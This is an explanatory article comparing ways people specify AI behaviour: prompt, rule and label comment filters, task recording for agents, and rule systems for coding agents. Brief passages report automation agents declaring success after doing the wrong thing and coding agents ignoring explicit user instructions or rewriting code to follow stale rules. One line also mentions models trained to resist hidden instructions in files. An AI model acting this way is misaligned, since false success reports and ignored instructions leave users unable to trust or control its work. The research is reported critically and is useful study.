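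The test also contained far more abuse than most comment sections do, because the researchers had balanced the pool so that an automatic detector rated about half of the comments toxic. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up to the experiment, cites an estimate that about 6% of Reddit comments break widely shared norms. If the broad filter kept the same error rates on 1,000 comments, 60 of them unwanted, it would catch about 45 of those 60 and wrongly remove about 289 others, so its precision would fall from 0.57 to 0.13. The real fall would probably be smaller, since everyday comments are easier to tell from abuse than heated ones about gun control.

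### Why the prompts stopped improving

On average, prompt filters reached 95% of their peak F1 within five minutes and 95% of their peak recall within seven. People then changed their prompts less and less, while in the other two systems they kept labelling comments or adding keywords. The F1 lead of prompts over rules shrank from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.133 at ten and 0.105 at fifteen. The experiment ended too soon to show whether rules would have caught up.

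Precision levelled off or fell slightly for both rules and prompts, because users mostly added new categories of unwanted comments and seldom narrowed the ones they had. Narrowing took more thought, but it was the only way to restore a comment that the filter had wrongly removed. If a prompt about insults removes "don't be a fool", adding a second prompt about threats will not bring it back. The user has to rewrite the first prompt, and a careless rewrite can let through comments that the filter had rightly caught.

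People struggled to put the distinctions they needed into words. One wanted the model to distinguish minor attacks on someone's character from seriously harmful ones. Another could not get it to separate threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill".

The model's behaviour was also puzzling at times. One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and its owner could only guess that a prompt about harmful descriptions was the cause. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into a prompt as an example and complained that "it still wouldn't remove it". A phrase pasted into a rule always matches itself, but the model interprets an example in a prompt together with the rest of the text. The system's fixed instructions may have made this worse, since they allowed removal only if a comment "completely satisfied" the user's prompt. Coding agents can similarly fail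 to follow stored instructions. In a comment filter, a simple check for exact copies would have caught the pasted comment, but not others like it.

Many participants responded by making their prompts more like rules or sets of examples. Some listed words, as in "Remove texts that refer to people as stupid, dumb, idiots", hoping that the model would catch other spellings without generalising any further. Others kept adding misclassified comments as examples, and four people had more than five in their prompts by the end. One interviewee thought that many similar examples just confused the model.

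Knowing the cause of an error did not always help either. The rule system showed exactly which phrase was responsible, so users could easily add a missing spelling. Seeing the phrase helped less when it was abusive in one comment and harmless in another.

Promptimizer, which used the same version of GPT-4, was designed to make refinement easier. It divides a filter into a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what not to catch. The system groups the filter's mistakes by cause and proposes small changes, each adding or editing one entry in a list. The user can pick which mistakes to address, explain the reason for a label and choose among the proposed changes.

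Sixteen students made three rounds of changes this way. For comparison, a program revised the same starting filters, using only the students' labels.

| | Starting filter | After guided changes | After automatic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.711 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| Recall | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| Accuracy | 0.570 | 0.638 | 0.630 |

With help, then, people could keep improving their filters, but once again the gain was in recall. Precision hardly moved, even though users now had a separate list for what to leave alone. Their guidance also brought no measurable advantage over the automatic program. (The study reports that F1 rose from 0.710 to 0.756, but those values don't fit the rest of its figures. F1 can never exceed the average of precision and recall, which was only 0.61 at the start and 0.66 at the end.)

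All 16 students nevertheless preferred to guide the changes themselves, and they rated the guided method as more effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, and that a test on 100 comments would not fully measure this benefit. Some students, however, had no particular mistake in mind and fixed the first one they saw. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a few memorable examples, or the effort people had put in, may have swayed the ratings.

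### When each method was easiest

Participants in the three-way comparison found labelling easiest when they recognised unwanted comments on sight but could not describe them. They rated it less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other two methods. One trusted the algorithm to find patterns in the labels more than "me looking at everything and trying to build my own". People who already knew what they wanted were less happy with labelling. One wanted to remove calls for violence but was not shown enough of them to label. Another worried that the filter would learn to remove comments about Texas if all the unwanted comments happened to mention it.

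Prompts were easiest for people with clear, general preferences, such as removing hate speech. One participant pointed out that a rule might need all 1,000 offensive words, whereas ten in a prompt would be enough for the language model to generalise. Prompts could also express relationships that word lists could not. A participant who wanted to remove personal attacks on an organisation made one list of attacks and another of organisations, but a comment can contain a word from each list without attacking the organisation.

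Rules worked best for filtering out a specific topic or event. One participant would have used them to avoid all mention of a distressing event, such as a bombing that had affected them personally. A short list of words would be enough for this, while a prompt might also remove comments on related subjects.

When participants ranked the three methods for use in real life, there were no significant differences. Prompts had higher F1 scores, but participants also cared about how much abuse they had to read while building a filter. They reviewed an average of 53 comments with prompts, 127 with rules and 133 with labels. They also cared about transparency, which led some to choose rules even though they thought prompts were better at catching unwanted comments.

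People also minded different errors. One participant wanted to see even infuriating opinions, to avoid an echo chamber. Another was happy to lose some harmless posts because there would always be more to read. These two should choose different filters, even if one has a higher F1 score.

The same person may also want different things from different filters. In the follow-up study, ten YouTube creators spent three weeks using Puffin, a tool based on Promptimizer. They built 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for comments they wanted to find, such as ideas for new videos. One creator wanted precise control over a filter that removed comments but was content with the easiest option for one that only collected them. The study recorded the creators' opinions of their filters but did not measure accuracy.

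### When the user's standard changes

People often work out what they want while they are labelling, but all these measurements treat their labels as a fixed standard. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Their work included the experiment in which people relabelled websites after four weeks and contradicted themselves on nearly a fifth of them. The labellers were nine machine-learning experts, so inexperience does not explain the result. Amershi (2016) reports in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* that six of the nine had changed significantly on a test of symmetry, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. These six had therefore shifted their standards and were not just making random slips.

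A user's earlier labels stay the same when their standard changes. Suppose someone starts by marking mild insults for removal, then reads much worse comments and decides that mild insults can stay. If the teaching set contains five mild insults marked "Remove" and five marked "Keep", the classifier will give the next one about a 50% chance of removal. The label system selects comments with such uncertain predictions for the user to label, so it will probably show more mild insults. The new labels may eventually outweigh the old ones, but correcting the five old labels would be quicker. The system's list of past removals would help the user find them. Someone whose standard had become stricter would need a list of past "Keep" decisions, which the system didn't offer.

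A written rule or prompt stays the same until the user edits it. One participant in the three-way comparison preferred labels because people may not notice that their preferences have changed after they have "explicitly set them in stone".

Structured labelling makes old decisions easier to find and revise. Someone sorting pages into "Cat" and "Not Cat" can put doubtful ones into named groups, such as "Lions", within either category. If they later decide that lions don't count as cats, they can move the whole group at once. In a controlled experiment, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling. According to Amershi, participants also revised their labels more often and preferred the method. Consistent labels should help a classifier but don't guarantee a good one, since a person can apply a bad standard consistently.

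Filters are also harder to test when people's standards change. Participants in the three-way comparison labelled their test comments first, then read many more while building their filters. If their views changed along the way, a filter that matched their new standard would have scored lower on the earlier labels. This may have put labels and rules at a slight disadvantage, since people read more than twice as many comments with those methods as with prompts.

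*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), an experiment on research ideas, corrected for changes in participants' standards. Participants rated some of the same ideas in both rounds, and the researchers subtracted the change in those ratings from the ratings of new ideas. This method could be adapted to comment filters. Asking people to relabel 20 of their 100 test comments at the end would at least show how much their standard had changed.

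### Which findings hold for newer models

No one seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with a 2025 or 2026 model, so it is unknown how large the advantage of prompts is today. Newer models follow instructions better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 and probably make fewer odd mistakes, such as removing "Jessica is the best". More recent studies still report several of the same problems, though on other tasks and not always with the latest models.

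People still have trouble describing what they want in advance. In *Bonsai* (2025), 15 people built 36 social media feeds from plain-language descriptions. One person's list of things to avoid included news, politics and "discussions", which, taken literally, would exclude much of a social network's content. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interview that helps people find the gaps in such descriptions. Participants significantly preferred the resulting Bluesky feeds to feeds based on descriptions they wrote unaided. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for scoring text with language models, notes that people discover and revise their criteria as they read a model's output. Many tools nevertheless require users to specify their criteria at the start.

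Removing too much also remains a problem. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports tests of a language model that used only text to apply people's rules to recommended content. In one test, the model should have blocked 39 of 266 items. It caught 32 of them but also blocked 109 others, for a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.23. Precision in two further tests was 0.24 and 0.48. This model was the researchers' simple baseline, so a better design may well do better, but the results still show how quickly precision falls when most content is harmless.

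The complaint that changing a prompt had no effect has a more recent parallel in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which reversed the criterion a language model was using to judge answers to health questions. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a check by hand. Judging a long health answer is also harder than judging a short comment. Even so, a user who edits a prompt should check that the decisions have changed.

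A better model can't make up for information that the filter never sends it. Participants in the original experiment wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the model received only the comments and no information about the video. Creators who used Puffin had the same problem. One built a filter for irrelevant comments that hardly worked, and another found that a filter for personal attacks caught insults two commenters had aimed at each other. Rewriting the prompt would not have helped in either case, because the filter needed the video's content or the rest of the conversation.

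## Recording a task on screen for a software agent to repeat

Filing an invoice takes a series of steps in several programs, and most people find such a task easier to do than to describe. In programming by demonstration, the system records the user performing the task and turns the recording into a procedure it can repeat. But a single recording does not show which details of the steps matter.

### One invoice, 81 procedures

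Suppose a user records themselves filing one invoice from a printing firm. They save the invoice in a folder called "March", go to row 18 of a spreadsheet, type the amount, 240, and pick the category "Office". Each of these details could be fixed, variable or conditional.

| Recorded detail | Fixed | Variable | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder "March" | Always "March" | The month on the invoice | The month on the invoice, unless its accounts are closed |
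| Row 18 | Always row 18 | The next empty row | The next empty row, unless the supplier already has one |
| Amount 240 | Always 240 | The total on the invoice | The total, but ask the manager first if it is over 1,000 |
| Category "Office" | Always "Office" | The supplier's usual category | The usual category, unless the invoice is for a gift |

Four details with three readings each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 procedures, and all of them fit the recording. If the user records a second invoice, from an airline in April for 310, the fixed readings no longer fit and 16 procedures remain. A third ordinary invoice may not rule out any of these, because they differ only in unusual cases. To teach the limit of 1,000 by demonstration, the user has to wait for a large invoice or invent one.

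Language models have made the variable details much easier to learn because they can use common sense to rule out many of the fixed readings. Hardly anyone wants to enter 240 for every invoice, for example. Users still have to supply most of the conditions, because a model cannot infer a private rule about the manager.

### Why the early systems failed

In *Programming by Demonstration*, Lau and Weld (1999) called earlier methods of generalising from recordings brittle and proposed machine learning instead. Machine learning did not make the systems popular. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) drew on three systems she had helped to build and named poor usability as a critical barrier to adoption.

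SMARTedit learned to reformat text from the user's edits to the first line or two. It kept track of all the programs that fitted the examples so far, and each new example ruled some out. If the user made a mistake, the examples could rule out every program, and the user had to start again.

Sheepdog learned to repair laptop network settings from recordings of experts. Nobody could read the resulting model, and the only way to correct it was to record another repair and retrain. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy is not enough if the other 1% can be destructive. Errors also add up over a long task. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 35-step task without a mistake only about 70% of the time.

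CoScripter, which automated tasks on the web, made procedures readable by writing each one as a list of steps in nearly ordinary English. Users could change a step by editing the text. But CoScripter sometimes misinterpreted a step, took the wrong actions and still reported that it had finished successfully. Being able to read the steps did not help users catch these errors, since few of them, according to Lau, watched closely enough to notice.

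### Asking the user to explain a click

*SUGILITE* (2017) introduced a phone assistant that people could teach by demonstrating tasks in their usual apps. *Demonstration + Natural Language* (Li, Mitchell and Myers, 2021) summarises five years of work on the assistant and gives the example of a user who taps a restaurant in a list. The tap looks the same whether the user wants the restaurant with the most reviews, the one offering 1,000 bonus points or the cheapest steakhouse.

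SUGILITE can ask the user to explain a tap aloud. It then finds everything on the screen that matches the explanation, and outlines the intended item in red and any others in yellow. If the user says "the steakhouse" and three restaurants match, the yellow outlines show that the explanation needs another detail, such as "the cheapest".

SUGILITE also uses the user's words to identify which parts of a task can vary. If someone says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then taps "Iced Cappuccino" on a menu, SUGILITE matches the phrase to the menu item and treats the other drinks on the menu as alternatives. Users can also state conditions, such as ordering the drink only if the weather is hot. SUGILITE prompts the user to explain how to tell whether it is hot, and the user can point to the temperature in a weather app and set a threshold.

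Teaching SUGILITE a task took three to six times as long as doing it by hand. A user therefore has to repeat the task at least three to six times before the teaching saves any time, and more often if they have to watch the runs. SUGILITE also could not learn loops, such as ordering one of every drink on a menu.

### ALLOY: from a recording to an editable workflow

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that replaces most of this questioning with inference by language models. The extension records clicks, typing, selected text and page visits, and information about the page elements involved. One model extracts the user's goal and constraints, and another groups the actions into phases. A third combines the results into a workflow, a diagram of subtasks such as "search for flights". Each subtask has a written prompt that gives its purpose, inputs, steps and a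 fallback in case something is missing from the page. A separate browser agent carries out each subtask.

Users can inspect the diagram, add or delete subtasks, change their order, record a subtask again or rewrite its prompt. In one case from the study, the agent used the wrong departure details for a flight, and the user corrected them in that subtask's prompt. In another, the user reconnected two independent subtasks so they would run at the same time.

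ALLOY instructs its models to keep every recorded value when they first build a workflow. It decides which details can vary only when the user later asks for something similar, such as a trip to New York instead of Chicago, because the new request gives some evidence of what can change. One model then replaces the specific values with placeholders, and another fills them in to suit the request. But the second model is also instructed to leave out the detailed steps and write a general description of each subtask. The reused workflow could therefore omit a step the user always takes, such as checking the airline's own site before buying, even though the original workflow included it.

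Li and colleagues acknowledge that the workflows lack explicit conditions, loops and error recovery. The user filing invoices could write the limit of 1,000 into a subtask's prompt, but the diagram would not show it as a branch.

### What the ALLOY study measured

Twelve people aged 20 to 24 each completed three tasks. They recorded one with ALLOY, built a workflow for another by hand in the same editor, and gave a single agent a written prompt for the third. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

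| Task | ALLOY | Built by hand | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend away | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gathering news on visa policy | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

ALLOY's lead over prompting comes entirely from the easiest task. On the other two tasks, five of eight people were satisfied with ALLOY and six of eight with prompting. Only four people tried each method on each task, so none of these differences means much. Workflows built by hand did about as well as recorded ones, so dividing the task into visible subtasks may have helped more than recording it did.

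The ratings favour ALLOY more clearly. For the two harder tasks, people rated their overall experience 6.1 out of 7 with ALLOY and 4.0 with prompting (p = 0.015). They also found ALLOY easier to set up. One participant said, "I already know how to do (the task)", and wanted the system to learn from that. The study therefore suggests that people find recording a more comfortable way to teach than prompting, but it doesn't show that recording is more reliable.

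All 12 participants adapted their recorded workflow to a similar task within two attempts. The researchers did not ask them to do this with the other methods, so there is nothing to compare this result with.

ALLOY updates its diagram while the user is still recording, which could let people catch a misunderstanding early. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the diagram changing. People look at the task they are performing, so a system can't count on them to review its interpretation at the same time.

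### Recording a skill in Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, released a commercial version of the idea. Sood's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported the launch and suggested uses such as organising invoices in a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains the procedure. The user starts a recording in Cowork, the part of the Claude app for delegating tasks, and performs the task for up to about ten minutes. The app captures the screen, clicks and typing, as well as speech unless the user mutes the microphone. Claude then writes a skill, a set of instructions it can load for later tasks.

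Anthropic recommends talking while recording, because narration can explain why the user skips a step or how they choose between two options. For example, someone filing the invoice for 240 can say that anything over 1,000 goes to the manager first, a rule that the recorded actions alone would not show.

Claude proposes the skill, and the user can expand it to read the text before saving or dismissing it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude may propose changes to that skill instead. After saving, the user can edit, share or delete the skill. In a tutorial on recurring reports, Anthropic describes a skill as a plain-text file in a folder, so users can read one without technical training.

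Anthropic keeps screenshots from the recording but not the video or audio. The screenshots are stored in the Cowork task where Claude analysed the recording, and deleting the task removes them. The saved skill is stored in a separate list, and nothing in the documentation suggests that deleting the task changes it. A user who wants to withdraw a recording therefore has to edit or delete the skill as well, because if Claude copied a client's name into the instructions, the name will remain there after the screenshots are deleted.

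Losing the audio also makes later review harder. Suppose the user mentioned the limit of 1,000 and Claude left it out of the skill. The screenshots show an invoice for 240 but not the remark, so the best time to catch the omission is before saving, while the user still remembers what they said.

Anthropic's documentation gives no figures for how often a recorded skill works on a new case. The closest evidence comes from a research system that writes skills in a similar format.

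### What 350 recordings added

*Work2Skill* (2026) tested whether language models complete computer tasks better with skills derived from human recordings. The researchers collected 350 recordings, which totalled about eight and a half hours and averaged more than 30 actions each. They discarded any recording that left out important steps or ended with an incorrect result. A language model then examined each recording, looked again at unclear moments and wrote a skill.

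The model's instructions for writing skills address the invoice problem by having it replace names, dates and amounts with descriptions of where to find them, but keep formulas, thresholds, quantities and the order of steps. The model is also instructed to leave out misclicks and turn anything uncertain into a check that the agent can make on the screen.

The researchers tested four models on 64 personal and office tasks from MyPCBench and 286 general computer tasks from OSWorld-Verified, both of which are benchmarks. They also changed the requirements of the 64 tasks, for example by asking for a flight to another city on another day, and reused the old skills. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit on many tasks. Each cell shows the score without a skill and then with one.

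| Model | MyPCBench | MyPCBench, changed tasks | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 | 74.5 → 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 | 27.5 → 33.4 |

When agents repeated the tasks that people had demonstrated, the skills raised the mean score by 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on OSWorld-Verified. The changed tasks are a better test of how well the skills generalise, and the gains there were similar, at 3.93 to 8.64 points. Every changed task used the same application as the original, so the results do not show whether a skill learned on one airline's booking site would work on another's.

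Partial credit makes the agents look more dependable than they were. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 15 of the original 64 tasks without skills and in 31 with them, while Opus 4.8 did so in 27 without skills and 32 with them. Even with a skill based on a successful recording of the same task, the best agent missed at least one requirement in half the tasks.

The recordings seem to have contributed to the gains. When the researchers removed the still images linked to each action, GPT-5.5's score fell by 10.63 points, back to its level without a skill, although the model could still sample the video. But a good demonstration is of little use if the instructions derived from it are poor. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.08 points from skills that the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings.

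### What Work2Skill leaves untested

Along with each recording, the model received a written description of the task, which it treated as the definitive statement of what the user wanted. Such a description removes much of the ambiguity in a recording, but someone recording an everyday task may not provide one.

The screening also removed the recordings that would cause a lay user the most trouble. Real users forget steps, click the wrong thing and record a task before they have fully worked out how to do it. *Work2Skill* does not measure how often such mistakes end up in a skill.

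Nobody reviewed or edited the skills either. The experiments show that an agent can benefit from a skill that a language model wrote. They don't test whether a user could spot a bad rule in a skill, fix it and get better results. The poor results with the weaker model's skills suggest that the wording matters, so a careless edit could do harm. A useful experiment would give lay users skills with a few known errors, let them edit the text, and test the edited skills on new cases.

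One of the published skills shows how hard the review could be. It came from a recording in which someone booked a restaurant for ten people and saved two others as favourites. The request had not mentioned a time, and the skill has the agent keep the booking site's default. That may be a sensible reading of the recording, or it may make a rule of something accidental. The skill also limits the search for alternatives to the Scranton area, while treating the number of guests as variable. A reader who knows what the user wants can settle both points in seconds, but must first stop to question sentences that sound reasonable.

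### Exact replay or a general procedure

A designer can avoid bad inferences by making the system replay the recorded actions exactly. This suits a task that is identical each time, such as opening the same five programs every morning. It fails when a button moves or a value should change. An exact replay would type 240 into row 18 again for the next invoice, regardless of its contents.

A general procedure can handle a new layout and a new amount, but it may leave out a step the user considers essential. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off in deciding how finely to divide a workflow, and suggest letting people specify critical subtasks in detail while leaving routine ones general. For invoices, a user could give an exact rule for payments over 1,000 and a loose description of how to find the right folder.

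*Work2Skill* includes some evidence that lists of recorded actions make poor guidance for current agents. The researchers gave agents the action descriptions produced by an earlier system, ShowUI-Aloha, as text. On OSWorld-Verified, all four models scored slightly lower with these lists than with no guidance, even though they were repeating the demonstrated tasks. The researchers had removed the earlier system's notes on its reasoning and expected results, so this is not a fair test of ShowUI-Aloha. The agents could also depart from the list, which a true replay would not allow.

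If the agent replays a recording exactly, the reviewer has to look for values that should change from run to run and for steps that depend on where something appears on the screen. If the agent follows a general procedure instead, the reviewer has to check where each rule came from, whether any exception is missing, and which actions the agent may take without asking. Payments, deletions and sent messages deserve the most attention because they are hard to reverse.

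In both cases the reviewer must also check the finished work, since an agent can report success after going wrong, as CoScripter did. Running the procedure again on the recorded invoice is a weak test, because all 81 procedures pass it. A better test uses an invoice for more than 1,000, from a supplier that already has a row, dated in a month whose accounts are closed, and has the agent stop before it saves or sends anything.

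## Turning a user's correction into a lasting rule for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of their turns.

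Some corrections concern only the task in hand. Others should hold from then on, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. Users can write these into an instruction file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. A memory system can also save them from the conversation and retrieve them later. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, present a system that turns a correction into a rule and then checks, during later tasks, whether the agent is keeping it. (The first version of the paper, *Getting Better at Working With You*, called the system TRACE.)

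### Agents that have the rule and break it

Zhou and colleagues first measured how often agents repeat a mistake that a user has already corrected. They went through about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether any debug files remained at the end. They drew the rules and memories from the other 123 cases. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

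| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with their scope and criteria, checked during the task | 70.1% |

Removing the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so clutter doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The 29 checks on six models gave 174 results, so one percentage point is about two results. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports a similar finding. In 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, neither the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines) nor the position of an instruction in it detectably affected compliance, though the instruction tested was trivial.

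One of the user's complaints, paraphrased, was "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Mem0 would save this as a statement that the user prefers debug files to be removed before a task ends. The agent may retrieve the statement and even repeat it in its plan, but still leave the files behind, because it reads the statement at the start and has to act on it much later, when the code works and the task looks complete. Unlike the memory, the checked version of the rule triggers a search of the folder at that point, because it specifies when to look and what to look for.

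In logs of real work, too, forgetting appears to be the smaller problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found about 16,000 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Nearly three quarters of those cases happened because the agent didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received. Loss of earlier context caused only 4% of all episodes. A language model assigned these causes and agreed with human experts 72% of the time, so the shares are approximate, but the gap is large.

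In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real instruction files against the code that agents then produced. The agents always followed 54% of the instructions and never followed 37%. Half of the instructions had three or fewer opportunities to apply, which makes such extremes likely, but the split remained when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five opportunities. About three in ten of the automatic checks in a sample did not test quite what the instruction said.

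The last condition in the diagnostic added both a more precise form of the rule and a check on the result, so either or both could have caused the jump to 70.1%. The rates also come from one person's recurring complaints, so they cover only things that agents kept getting wrong.

### From a remark to a rule

Zhou and colleagues illustrate TellOnce with a user who says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." Comments are notes in the code for human readers, and an agent tidying a file might well delete them.

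A language model first checks, from this message alone, whether it might contain something worth learning. Borderline messages usually pass, because later steps can still reject them. A remark such as "Looks good" is rejected at this step.

TellOnce then reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is referring to. It notes what the user rejects, what remains acceptable and what should carry over to later tasks, and supports each point with the user's exact words.

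Next, TellOnce determines the instruction's scope. "Refactor this file" is a task, and "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary limit, so neither becomes a rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a lasting rule for one project. If TellOnce can't determine what the user wants or where it should apply, it stores no rule. The remark about workarounds specifies a project, so the resulting rule applies only there. It allows the agent to reword a comment as long as the comment still gives the reason.

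Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions for which the correct decision was known. TellOnce rejected all 48 temporary instructions and held back all 24 that did not make clear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting ones, and two independent judges agreed that 105 of the 120 had kept their meaning, so the system lost or distorted about one in eight. The researchers had generated the instructions from fixed patterns, and a real user's complaints would probably be harder to interpret.

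### Building a check and testing it

After comparing the new rule with the existing ones, TellOnce tries to build a check. Ordinary code can handle a few simple rules, such as a word limit that always applies. Checking the workaround rule takes judgement, so TellOnce writes a specification for a language model that states when the rule applies, what evidence the model needs and what counts as a violation.

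A wrong check could be worse than none, since it would push the agent to "fix" good work. TellOnce therefore invents three to nine test cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and at least one where it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the intended answers, and then the check runs on all of them. TellOnce rejects the check after a single disagreement and can revise it up to three times. If no version passes, a clear rule remains as advice to the agent, while an ambiguous rule becomes inactive and the agent never sees it. Unless the system reports this, the user may assume the correction took effect.

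Many rules never get a check. In a test with 31 rules, 19 concerned things the system could not reliably judge from what it observed, and only eight of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed. The remaining 23 would have been advice at best. Voria and colleagues could inspect only the finished files, which don't show whether an agent obeyed an instruction to run a particular tool. A checker that also had access to the agent's commands could detect whether the tool was run.

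### The rule in a later task

When the user sends a new request, TellOnce shows the agent the rules that seem relevant, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. TellOnce can then check the agent's work before the agent acts, after it changes a file, and before it replies.

Suppose the project contains the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections", and the agent edits that file.

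| What the checker finds | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The code still retries, but the reason has gone | Violated |
| The comment now reads "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once" | Satisfied |
| The file belongs to another project | Not applicable |
| The system has no record of the old comment | Unknown |

TellOnce can block a forbidden action before it happens, but in the first case the agent has already saved the file, so TellOnce can only ask for a revision. It makes at most three such requests per user message, to prevent an endless loop, and the agent can appeal once with evidence that the judgement was wrong. A judgement of "unknown" doesn't count as compliance, but the agent can continue working.

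In a test on 48 pieces of work, the checker made three mistakes. Picking the relevant rules was harder. TellOnce found 93% of the rules that applied when it had 47 to choose from, but only 80% when it had 497. After a user has corrected an agent for years, the system could fail to apply some old corrections that it still stores.

### When the user changes their mind

A user may later say something that conflicts with a rule without meaning to change it. If the user has asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" applies only to the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" revises the rule. TellOnce attaches an exception to the rule it limits instead of storing it as a separate rule, so the two can't contradict each other later.

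TellOnce requires every change to the rules to be based on the user's own words, and it discards any proposed change that removes a requirement the user hasn't explicitly retracted. A user who stops mentioning debug files, for example, may have stopped because the agent now deletes them. If the system treated that silence as a retraction, the agent would leave the files behind again and the user would have to repeat the complaint.

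Zhou and colleagues tested revision on 16 real corrections from three users. TellOnce chose the right kind of change in 15 cases and applied it to the right rule in 13 of those. Most errors occurred when several rules were closely related. The test was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not study preferences that change repeatedly over long periods.

Rules that stay in force until someone retracts them can mislead an agent after a project's conventions change. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its habits and forgets to update the file. Two agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file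 anyway. Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

These agents seem to follow their rules far more reliably than the ones that left debug files behind. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of rule. A coding convention applies whenever the agent writes code, whereas cleanup comes at the end, when nothing in the task calls for it.

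Xu and Wu attribute agents' use of outdated instructions to the way models rank their sources. Developers train models to put instructions above anything they read in a file, so that hidden text in a file can't take control of them. Even an outdated instruction therefore ranks above the code. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when the two disagree raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%. This only helps when the code shows what the team now does. If a user no longer cares about debug files, the agent can't learn that from the project, and a system that enforces the old rule will constrain the agent more than a text file would.

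GitHub's Copilot agents check a memory against the current code before using it and delete it after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). Expiry suits facts about a project, which go out of date on their own, but users might have to repeat a correction about a personal preference every month.

### Tests with simulated users

For the main tests, Zhou and colleagues wrote three user profiles, each with its own preferences, conditions and exceptions, and had a language model play the users. The agents worked through a set of learning tasks and received corrections. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

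The two benchmarks were ClawArena, in which agents answer a series of questions about a set of files that changes along the way, and part of MemoryArena, in which they plan group trips. The strongest competing system was *PGMem* (2026), a memory system that links each sign of a user's preference to the events behind it, so that newer evidence can revise an older preference. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences.

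| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
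| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

The measure is strict. If five preferences apply to a question and an agent follows each 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will violate at least one on 67% of questions.

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six rows, but for Sol on MemoryArena it led PGMem by only three points, and its results varied by more than that between users. Its task scores still stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing system's.

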